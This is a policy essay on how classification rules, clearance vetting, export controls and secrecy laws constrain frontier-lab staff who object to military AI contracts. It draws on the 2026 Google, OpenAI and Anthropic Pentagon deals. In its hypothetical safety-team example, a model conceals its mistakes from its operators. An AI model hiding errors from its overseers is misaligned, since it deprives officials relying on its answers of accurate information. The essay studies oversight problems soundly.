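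If one of these researchers concluded that the Pentagon had crossed a red line, they could share the details only with people at OpenAI or in government who had clearance and a need to know, not with uncleared colleagues or journalists. If OpenAI then canceled the contract, it might be unable to tell most of its staff why.

The cleared employees are still a safeguard, because without them nobody at OpenAI could examine a classified use. But they may also be the company's only witnesses, and they could go to prison for describing what they saw. The rest of the staff have to trust the arrangement, because they cannot tell whether the cleared researchers found nothing wrong or objected and were overruled.

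A dispute over one clause in an OpenAI contract shows how little uncleared staff can check. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. The contract that OpenAI signed on February 27 has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all its text. OpenAI's denial may well be true, but an uncleared employee who trains the company's models has no way to confirm it.

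The Google and xAI records that The Intercept obtained contain no oversight section. This is only weak evidence that the companies have no oversight arrangement, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

### The April letter

Google employees began organizing two months before their company signed its classified contract. In February, about 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and more than 100 DeepMind employees signed a separate internal letter against weapons work. In March, more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic in a court brief. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its work on Gemini models.

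The largest protest was a letter that reached Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on April 27. By that evening it had more than 600 signatures, including more than 20 from directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). A week later a DeepMind researcher put the total at around a thousand. About a third of the early signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

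The letter's signatories asked Google to refuse all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". On an air-gapped network, the company could not see what users asked or what they did with the answers. The organizers also said the contract limits Google was then proposing were unenforceable because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. According to Quartz (2026), the signatories also called for full disclosure of existing defense contracts and a standing ethics board that included employees.

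Anthropic's experience supports the argument about what employees can know. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the military had used Anthropic's models to help identify targets in Iran. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. If a chief executive cannot find out whether his company's tools were used in a strike, a research engineer is unlikely to be able to.

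The letter's remedy is more debatable. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, signed it although he did not think refusing all classified work was the right policy. His *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a 25-page alternative that he wrote in his own time. It proposed binding limits on use, audits designed to respect classification, and a review body under the chief scientist. A yearly report to all AI staff would disclose any case in which executives overruled that body. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, sent Turner to two senior policy staff. Turner says they did not give him an assessment of the plan before Google signed the contract. He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the plan, but thinks Google could then have declined the contract.

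Google signed at 4 p.m. on the day it received the letter, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google had been negotiating for weeks, so the timing does not show that executives weighed the letter and rejected it. Google said publicly that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, and a memo to staff said that it "proudly" worked with the military. But the DeepMind researcher told Nolan that management had never explicitly acknowledged the agreement to staff, and that many colleagues did not know about it. Turner learned of the signing at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group chat.

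### Why employees won less in 2026

Google employees had less room to organize than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had since shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. This probably reduced the number of signatures, but employees still organized. Turner's post in a DeepMind discussion channel drew more than 125 heart reactions. He wrote privately to the people who had reacted, and he and a few friends collected about 250 signatures for a petition to Dean in a day or two. The letter to Pichai also drew hundreds of signatures before Google signed the contract, and management went ahead knowing that many employees objected.

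Layoffs may have made those signatures less threatening. The same former employee said that cost-cutting had reduced workers' influence, and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. The DeepMind researcher agreed that shrinking staffs made protest harder. Turner thought mass resignations would not work, because AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He put his hopes in Dean, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner believed Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, but guessed from the final terms that Dean never made that threat.

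Google could easily defend its deal by pointing to rival suppliers. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and others, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Employees could no longer argue that a refusal would keep AI out of classified operations. But that argument was also weak in 2018, when Palantir was ready to take over Maven, and Google still gave in to its employees.

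The punishment of Anthropic is a stronger explanation, because it made refusal riskier. In 2018 Google gave up a contract then worth a few million dollars. In 2026 its executives had just seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every defense contractor. Turner warned Google's lawyers that they would face the same threat in all future negotiations. But Google had already been moving toward military work for years. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022 and dropped its pledge against weapons work in February 2025. Fear of punishment may have determined the deal's terms and timing, but it cannot explain why Google wanted military business.

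The work had also changed. Nine engineers could delay the air gap because it was a separate feature that particular people had to build. Gemini is a general product, and the Pentagon was already using it for unclassified tasks. Researchers who improved its reasoning improved it for every customer, including the military, so they had no separate military task to refuse.

Employees can still block a project when its purpose is obvious. Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract in 2026, apparently after an ethics review. Such a review has little to examine when an agreement covers "all lawful purposes", because the agreement does not specify how the military will use the model.

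In March The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because of the Maven protests. The court brief for Anthropic had added to their concern that Google might back out again. Turner, who recruited Dean and several other signatories, believes that this concern slowed the deal. It also gave the Pentagon a reason to insist on terms that left Google no veto.

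### Resignations and a union at DeepMind

Some employees left Google over the agreement in the following months. Turner left on June 9 without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also resigned, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". When Turner published his essay, Mayrhofer was the only other person Turner knew of who had left over the deal. Dean had left by early August, but no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon.

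More resignations followed in October. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. Six months later she resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had recently left DeepMind or were about to leave. Liguori could explain her reasons at length without revealing a secret because the press had already described the contracts she objected to. None of these departures is known to have changed the agreement.

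British staff have also tried to gain formal bargaining power. On November 12 two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles union recognition disputes in Britain. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot whose result would legally bind Google. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. A union official said that management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

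By December 1 the union's supporters expected a vote soon. They want a collective agreement that lets staff refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially work that helps militaries automate killing, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). This would give London employees a right that their American colleagues largely lack. The right would be most useful to employees assigned to projects with a stated military purpose, and much less useful to the many who improve Gemini for all its users, unless Google also had to tell them what the military does with it.

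## What must a lab and its staff accept to do classified work?

OpenAI has promised to keep cleared researchers in the loop on its Pentagon work. Most of the conditions for clearing those researchers, and the company itself, are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a federal rule also known as 32 CFR Part 117. It is meant to keep secrets from spies. Foreign entities try thousands of times a year to obtain classified information and technology from industry, according to GAO, the congressional auditor. The manual does not mention employees who disagree with their company's work, but it limits who may see that work and requires companies to report on the people who see it.

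### Clearing the company

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it for work that requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets contractors for the Pentagon, publishes no processing time. It handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*. Staff who oppose classified work could use the wait to campaign against it, if they knew about the application. The manual forbids companies to use a facility clearance for promotion but lets them advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, so employees might first see a sign of the application in a job advertisement.

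Each classified contract comes with a security specification, form DD 254, which sets the clearance level the work requires, names any special categories such as SCI, and points staff to the guidance on what to classify. The form also contains a standard clause that bars the company from publishing any information about the contract, even if unclassified, without government approval. A contract counts as classified if the work requires access to classified information, even if the contract itself contains none. Employees might therefore be free to read the terms but still get into trouble for quoting them to a reporter.

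Some managers must hold clearances. The company has to name a senior management official, a facility security officer and an official in charge of insider threats, though one person may hold more than one of these posts. The senior official must stay "fully informed of the facility's classified operations" and cannot delegate accountability for them. This helps an employee with a concern, because at least one senior person is supposed to know about the work. But the duty covers only operations at the company's facility, so Anthropic's chief executive would not have learned through it whether the military had used Claude in a particular strike.

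Other executives and directors can remain uncleared if the government agrees. The board then passes a resolution excluding them from classified information and affirming that their positions do not let them adversely affect the company's classified contracts. A director who joined the board to oversee safety could be among those excluded, and an employee could not take classified test results to that director.

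Foreign ownership complicates clearance but does not rule it out. The government asks whether a foreign investor could gain access to secrets or interfere with the contract. If the investor has a small stake and no board seat, a board resolution may be enough. If the investor is entitled to a seat, the company may need a security control agreement, which requires at least one cleared American to join the board as an outside director. If foreigners control the company, they may have to hand their voting rights to cleared Americans. This matters for labs that have raised money abroad, such as OpenAI, whose largest investors include Japan's SoftBank.

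The agreements for companies with foreign directors or owners also affect ordinary staff. The company must adopt a plan to keep non-citizen employees away from information they may not see, using distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas where appropriate. It must also set up a committee of cleared directors to protect classified information. The committee has no duty to consider whether a model is safe or its use is right, though employees might naturally take such concerns to it.

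Google DeepMind's London office could not hold an American facility clearance, because only companies organized under US law and located in the United States are eligible. Normally, its staff would need British clearances, and the US government would have to agree to share the classified information with Britain.

Every cleared company must run an insider-threat program, which gathers and reports information about employees who might misuse their access. The relevant records include personnel files as well as information from security and cybersecurity staff. Those files could include an official warning like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received for his memo to OpenAI's board. All cleared employees are trained each year to spot and report suspicious behavior. According to NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, an industry group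 has designed a one-hour course to replace a five-hour government one. An hour leaves little time to teach employees how to tell a disloyal colleague from an unhappy one.

A company that no longer wants to do classified work can ask the government to end its facility clearance. It must then return or dispose of its classified material as the government instructs. If management withdrew because its researchers had found something alarming, those researchers would lose access to their evidence.

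### Working in approved rooms

Work with sensitive compartmented information (SCI) must take place in an accredited facility, called a SCIF. An industry representative told NISPPAC, a federal advisory committee on industrial security, in March 2026 that facility accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) takes an average of 64 days to authorize a classified computer system, so a lab will probably wait longer for approval of its facility than of its computers.

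Staff leave their phones, smartwatches and personal laptops outside classified work areas. They cannot copy results to a home computer or take their notes with them. To compare results with a colleague in another city, they need an approved connection, and the colleague needs the same access. Contractors must also monitor activity on classified networks for signs of an insider threat.

These conditions would have prevented much of what Google employees did in 2026, when they organized and shared news through internal channels, private messages and Signal. Employees in a SCIF can discuss their work only in the room or on a network their employer monitors. After hours they could still use Signal to organize against military contracts in general, but they would have to leave out everything they had learned in the room, which might be the strongest part of their case.

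SCIF rules also limit the evidence employees can keep. At an ordinary lab, an employee who fears retaliation can keep a private record of when they warned a manager and what they said. If the warning contained classified details, the full record has to stay on the classified system, where the company or the government controls access to it.

### Clearing the person

Applicants for a security clearance must normally be US citizens. They fill in a long questionnaire, and investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then judge the case against the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which cover foreign influence, debt and drug use, among other subjects. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* applies the same standards to nuclear secrets. The manual gives applicants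 some protection from their employer, which may review the questionnaire only to check that it is complete and may not use the answers for anything else.

Getting a clearance takes more than six months on average. In September 2026 ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported DCSA's latest averages for contractor staff: 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance and 197 for an initial Secret clearance. The Top Secret figure included 97 days for the investigation and 126 for the decision that followed. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) lists much shorter government targets of 75 days for the tier that includes Top Secret positions and 40 for the tier that includes Secret ones.

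It is hard to tell whether waits are getting longer. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for a Top Secret clearance in March, but that figure excluded the slowest tenth of cases, which the September average included. The underlying data may also be poor. *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, an article on a job board, cites a December 2025 audit in which GAO found that 86 percent of a sample of agencies' timeliness statistics were inaccurate.

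Some applicants can start work sooner on a temporary clearance, which normally lasts no more than a year. The government can withdraw it if unfavorable information turns up, and the employee cannot appeal. A new researcher with a temporary clearance therefore has a strong reason to avoid starting arguments in the first year.

Someone with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate approval to see sensitive compartmented information (SCI), from the agency that controls it. Contractors told the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) that inefficiencies in this step had gone unresolved for more than a year. An Air Force pilot program cut the processing time by 60 to 80 percent, so some of the delay seems avoidable.

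The company must also limit its clearance requests to the minimum number of employees necessary for the work, and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. A lab therefore cannot remedy the isolation of employees on a secret project by clearing its whole safety department so that they have colleagues to consult.

### What cleared employees must report

A clearance comes with continuing duties. Another directive, SEAD 3, requires cleared employees to report foreign travel and close or continuing contacts with foreigners. *DOD Issues Final Rule Codifying the NISPOM*, a law firm's summary, notes that the industrial security manual extends these duties to contractors. At a frontier lab, where many colleagues and friends come from abroad, employees could have a lot to report. They must also report a journalist who seeks classified information from them, even if they reveal nothing. The company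 reports attempts by anyone, of any nationality, to draw information out of a cleared employee, which could include an outside safety evaluator who pressed too hard for details.

SEAD 3 also requires cleared employees to report colleagues who seem unwilling to follow security rules, and any activity that raises doubts about whether someone should keep a clearance. Those who fail to report can lose their own clearance. Suppose a researcher tells a friend on the project that she is thinking of taking her concerns to a newspaper. The friend must either report her or risk their own career. Most people can foresee this, and many would keep such thoughts to themselves. That would make it harder for employees to protest together, because joint protests usually begin with this kind of conversation.

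The company must report "adverse information" to the government, which includes anything that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or character. It must do so even if it fires the employee, though it may not report rumor or innuendo. Courts have held that contractors are not liable for defamation over reports the government requires. Had the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 held clearances, the company would probably have had to tell the government that it had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. That report could have followed them to their next cleared job, even though they dispute OpenAI's account.

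If an employee no longer wants to go through vetting or keep access to classified information, the company must report this to the government and give the employee's reason. A conscientious objector at an uncleared lab can just ask a manager for different work, but on a classified project the government would learn who had asked and why. The manual sets no penalty for asking, but someone who objects to one project and hopes to join another has more to lose from the report than someone who never wants classified work again.

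The government now monitors people with clearances continuously. In June 2026, DCSA replaced routine periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, with continuous vetting, which runs automated record checks and alerts officials to possible problems. About 984,000 contractor employees were enrolled by September, according to ClearanceJobs. The number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). People with unresolved alerts often keep working, but an open case can block a move to another contract or program. An employee with an open case who objects to a project might therefore have to either stay on it or leave classified work altogether.

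Classified work also requires a security clearance, which the employer does not control. When the government suspends or revokes a clearance, the company must cut off access immediately, whatever it thinks of the employee and whether or not an appeal is possible. A lab with one classified contract can move that person to other work. But if all of a lab's frontier research became classified, an employee who lost their clearance would be shut out of the profession, or at least out of work on the strongest American models.

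### Can lawful dissent count against an applicant?

SEAD 4 contains no guideline against criticizing the government, signing a petition or joining a union. Its first guideline, on allegiance, comes closest. It sets "no positive test for allegiance", so applicants do not have to prove their patriotism. The warning signs it lists involve sabotage, terrorism, sedition and sympathy with people who use force or other illegal means. Henderson (2019), who writes about clearance standards, reads the guideline as covering unlawful speech or involvement in unlawful action. On that reading, signing the April letter asking Google to refuse classified work would not count against an employee under this guideline.

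Since 2017 the guideline has also included a looser phrase, about placing the interests of another country above those of the United States. Henderson thinks this covers so much conduct that it belongs under a different guideline, on foreign preference. A researcher who has argued for sharing safety research with China, or for a treaty that would slow American labs, might have to explain that the argument was about everyone's safety. Most officials would presumably accept the explanation, but the wording does not require them to.

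The more serious risk comes from how an employee dissents. The guideline on personal conduct covers releasing an employer's proprietary information and breaking written commitments to an employer. The guideline on protected information also covers proprietary information, including unauthorized disclosure of it to the media. An employee who gave a reporter an internal safety report could fall under both guidelines, even if the report contained no government secrets and its release benefited the public. Aschenbrenner's document for outside researchers, which OpenAI treated as a leak, would raise the same questions, but dissent that revealed nothing confidential would not.

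Officials also have a good deal of latitude. They judge the "whole person", weighing all reliable information, favorable and unfavorable, according to DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021). A RAND guide for applicants lists discretion and judgment among the qualities they assess. SEAD 4 requires them to resolve any doubt in favor of national security, and a separate directive permits investigators to read public social media posts. An official who considered a public resignation letter reckless could call it poor judgment without mentioning the opinion in it. The employee would struggle to prove that the opinion was the real reason.

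The Pentagon's director of clearance hearings told NISPPAC that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. In one year, his office reviewed 1,024 draft statements of reasons for denying or revoking a clearance and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. These figures are hard to reconcile with large-scale political screening. But they exclude people who never applied because they expected to fail or did not want the work, and dissenters are probably overrepresented in that group.

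A president can also ignore the guidelines. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who, during the 2020 election campaign, had signed a public letter about emails said to belong to Joe Biden's son. More than a year later contractors complained to NISPPAC that they had received no formal guidance on former officials who lost clearances while sitting on company boards. Someone can therefore lose a clearance for signing a letter if the president takes an interest. But the signatories were prominent people in a bitter election dispute, so the case is weak evidence of how DCSA would treat an unknown engineer.

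### Who would be shut out

Citizenship rules would exclude far more people than dissent would. The manual requires companies to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require access to classified information. The government can grant a non-citizen a limited access authorization, but only in rare cases where a contract urgently needs that person's unusual skills and no suitable American is readily available. The authorization never covers Top Secret, nuclear or intelligence information, so its holder could not work on an SCI project. These restrictions apply equally to permanent residents and people on temporary visas. US law generally forbids employers from preferring citizens over permanent residents, but it makes an exception where a federal contract or regulation requires citizenship.

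Naturalized Americans can apply for a clearance. Under SEAD 4 they may keep a second passport, as ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) explained when the rule changed. But if an applicant has parents or siblings abroad, officials have to consider whether a foreign government could use them to put pressure on the applicant.

There is no public count of how many frontier lab employees are foreign citizens. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A list of 44 people on Meta's superintelligence team, leaked in July 2025, described half as coming from China. Neither source records citizenship, and many of these people may since have become American citizens.

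MacroPolo's figures imply that 63 percent of leading researchers at American institutions took their first degree abroad. If between one third and two thirds of that group remain foreign citizens, an SCI rule would exclude roughly 20 to 40 percent of leading researchers. The one-third to two-thirds range is an assumption, and the share excluded at any one lab could be below 20 percent or above 40 percent.

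This exclusion applies regardless of a person's views, so a Canadian who supports the military is as ineligible as one who opposes it. It still removes potential objectors, and some of them bring a perspective that their American colleagues may lack. For instance, OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance protects people in the United States, and an engineer with family in another country might be quicker to ask how the models are used there.

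Dissenters mostly exclude themselves, because an employee who thinks military AI is wrong is unlikely to spend eight months applying to work on it. Those who do apply will tend to be more comfortable with the project, even if vetting officials ignore their opinions. Managers choose whom to put forward, so they could strengthen this tendency without breaking any vetting rule.

### A safety team of ten

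A hypothetical example shows how these rules work together. Ten researchers test a lab's models for dangerous behavior. They share a folder of results, and any of them can discuss a concern with any other. Then the government commissions a new round of tests as an SCI project.

Three of the ten cannot take part because they are not US citizens. They are a Briton, an Indian on a work visa and a Chinese permanent resident. The company decides that the project needs five people, so two of the seven Americans have no need to know. One of the five starts her application, then withdraws because she objects to military work, and the company reports her reason. Another has parents in China, and his application is still pending when the other three receive Top Secret clearances after about eight months. Those three can begin work once they also have SCI access.

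Later the agency divides the project into two compartments. Two researchers handle the test results, and the third studies how officials use the model.

| Stage | Who can read the new test results | Pairs who can discuss them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project becomes SCI | 10 | 45 |
| While applications are pending | 0 | 0 |
| After three people gain access | 3 | 3 |
| After the split into compartments | 2 | 1 |

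The number of pairs falls faster than the number of people, because a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The second row describes a team in which nobody already had a clearance or received temporary access. If the government wanted results during those months, it would have to use other testers, who might not know the model as well.

Suppose the two researchers find that the model conceals its mistakes from its operators. They can discuss this in the SCIF and write a memo on the classified network, but they cannot show the memo to the head of safety if that person lacks access to the compartment. They also cannot ask their former teammate whether officials are relying on answers the model gets wrong. He knows how officials use the model but not that it conceals mistakes, so someone with access to both compartments would have to connect the two facts.

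Classification would also make it harder to complain anonymously. If it cut the number of people on a team who knew a result from ten to two, managers could probably guess which of the two had written an unsigned complaint about it. A joint complaint would also have at most two signatures, instead of up to ten.

The other eight can still help in some ways. They remember the tests they ran before the project became secret, and they can keep testing the lab's commercial models. If the fault is in a model that the lab also sells, they may find it on their own and raise it openly, but they can't look for it if it appears only in the version built for the government.

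Three of those eight are foreign citizens, three lack a need to know (including the teammate in the other compartment), and one is waiting for a decision. Vetting officials have not rejected anyone for their opinions, but the one American who openly objected to military work is no longer there to read the results.

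## Could the government classify research a private lab did on its own?

The safety team in that example lost access because an agency had commissioned the new tests. Most of what a frontier lab knows comes from research it paid for and carried out itself. The president's classification order does not cover that research, but several other laws cover parts of it.

This question became practical in late 2026, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every lab complied. The NSA was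 considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and demand a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or how the government would impose them. One of its anonymous sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

### The limit in the classification order

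Under Obama's Executive Order 13526, officials may classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it. The information must also fall into a listed category, and an official must be able to describe the damage its release could do. Much frontier AI research would fit the category for scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The main obstacle is the requirement for government ownership or control. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. An agency does not gain that power over a lab's research just because its officials consider the research alarming.

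The industrial security manual applies the same limit to companies that already hold clearances. The government can classify something a contractor develops outside a classified contract only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. A classified contract therefore does not allow the government to classify all of OpenAI's research.

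The order still appears to be in force with this test unchanged, but a president could rewrite it without asking Congress. A broader order would let officials mark more documents as classified. It would have less effect on people outside government, because prosecutors need a statute to punish a private citizen, and that statute has to satisfy the First Amendment.

### How a lab's own work could fall under the order

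If the Pentagon pays a lab to adapt a model for planning cyberattacks, officials can classify the adapted model and its test results because the lab produced them for the government. They cannot classify the general model that the lab had already trained at its own expense. Nor can they classify the lab's next commercial model, unless researchers build classified findings into it. A cleared researcher who learned from the Pentagon project that one training method greatly improved a model's hacking ability could not put that finding in a memo to the commercial team, and careful researchers would probably avoid the subject altogether.

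If a contractor, licensee or grantee produces information it believes should be classified, the order also requires it to protect that information and send it to the responsible agency, which has thirty days to decide whether to classify it.

Agencies own the results of the classified benchmarks that President Trump ordered in June 2026, but a lab owns the results of its own tests, even if the scores are the same. An employee who has seen only the lab's score is bound only by the employment contract, while one who has seen both might have to prove which score they were quoting. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) advises labs to consider which staff will need clearances for these evaluations. Staff who are cleared will have to keep the two sets of results separate.

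Giving a discovery to the government does not normally make it the government's property. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a public warning from December in which the NSA said that labs had disclosed recent cryptographic discoveries to the government. The agency can classify its own analysis of those discoveries, but a lab's proof should remain outside the order unless the agency paid for the research or supplied secret details that went into it.

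Who controls work done at a shared facility depends on the agreement for using it. A lab that rents computing time at a government site can keep its results if the agreement allows it. But the agreement could also give an agency ownership of the data or the right to decide who sees it, and the researchers may never have read those terms.

### Nuclear weapons information

Restricted Data is the one category that needs no connection to the government, and it is secret from its creation. The Atomic Energy Act defines it as data on designing, manufacturing or using nuclear weapons, producing the special nuclear material they need, or using that material to produce energy. A safety tester who got a model to produce a workable warhead design could therefore create Restricted Data by accident. Anyone who disclosed the design with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States could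 face up to ten years in prison.

The definition does not cover training methods or dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking. Congress would have to pass a new law to treat AI research the same way. Some people want such a law, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the Atomic Energy Act as a model for it.

The government has invoked the Act in court against people who had signed no secrecy agreement. In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication, and the judge agreed, holding that free speech did not protect information that could "nullify the right to free speech" by destroying life. About six months later another publication, the Press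 Connection, printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case.

Mark and Scher describe this as the only case in which a court has directly addressed information that is secret from birth. No appeals court ruled on the merits, so the decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that a judge may silence someone who never agreed to secrecy if the danger is concrete enough. It also shows that silencing people achieves little once others can work out the same facts, which is likely with mathematics. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's cryptography plan would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

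### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers purely private work, but only after someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. The owner can claim compensation.

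Anyone who knows of the order and deliberately discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years, even if they signed nothing. About 6,000 orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022, according to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. That total includes inventions the government paid for, so it overstates how often the Act restricts private research. Britain has a similar power over patent applications filed there.

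A lab can avoid the Act by not applying for patents, because the Patent Office can order secrecy only for applications it receives. Labs already protect many of their most valuable training methods as trade secrets. If a lab did receive an order, an employee could not describe the invention, even to explain why it was dangerous. The employee could still criticize the lab's other work, as far as their contract allowed.

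### Export controls

The Commerce Department can impose an export control on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were and including its own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

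Export law applies to staff inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt, but an engineer on a work visa could lose access to a model she helped build. CFR, a foreign policy think tank, notes that some of the people who created and maintain these models are foreign nationals.

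In a June 26 letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, the department allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The order's legal basis was strongest where it affected employees. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest case of controlled technology, and some staff work with the weights directly, while customers never receive them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, but doubts that using a model through the internet is. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. Its letter also relied on a rule about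 military intelligence users in a few countries, although the letter covered foreigners from every country. A company sued on June 23, and the department lifted the order a week later.

Export controls are a poor way to silence an American employee. The rules cover technical information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a warning that a model is unsafe usually contains none. They also exempt information that is already widely available. But an American who knowingly gave controlled details to a foreign colleague without a license could face up to twenty years in prison. To comply, a lab might divide its staff by nationality, much as a classified project would, which would leave an employee with fewer colleagues to discuss a concern with.

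The government might use these controls to enforce arrangements whose terms employees cannot read. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June order turned the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models into licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. In October, Conner (2026) still found it unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). A legal analysis in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. But a lab would have to be willing to sue, and one that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to comply.

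### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the government make a company accept defense contracts, so Hastings-Woodhouse treats it as a possible, though disputed, route to a central AI project. The act also lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business and demand the company's records. The Biden administration used this power in 2023 to make labs report large training runs and the results of safety tests.

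A compulsory order under the Act could bring a lab's work under the classification rules, because the lab would then be producing it for the government, though the Act itself gives officials no power to classify anything. How far such an order could go is uncertain. Companies may reject orders for items they do not supply, so officials would have a stronger case for demanding an existing model than for making a lab build a new one.

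Individual employees have more protection than their company. The Act's power to prioritize government contracts expressly excludes employment contracts. The government might force a lab to accept classified work, but it could not use this power to make a researcher do the work or sign a secrecy agreement. The lab could still fire the researcher for refusing.

### The precedent in cryptography

The government has tried before to control civilian mathematics. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, a field that had largely belonged to the NSA. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing such papers might violate arms export rules. But in 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using those rules to stop private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

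That April, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had tried to patent. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received one for a voice scrambler. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew his order after about two months. It lifted Nicolai's later that year. The protest worked partly because Davida's chancellor took his side. A company hoping for government contracts might not do the same for an employee.

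The NSA then turned to persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. Authors could ignore the agency's requests for changes. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

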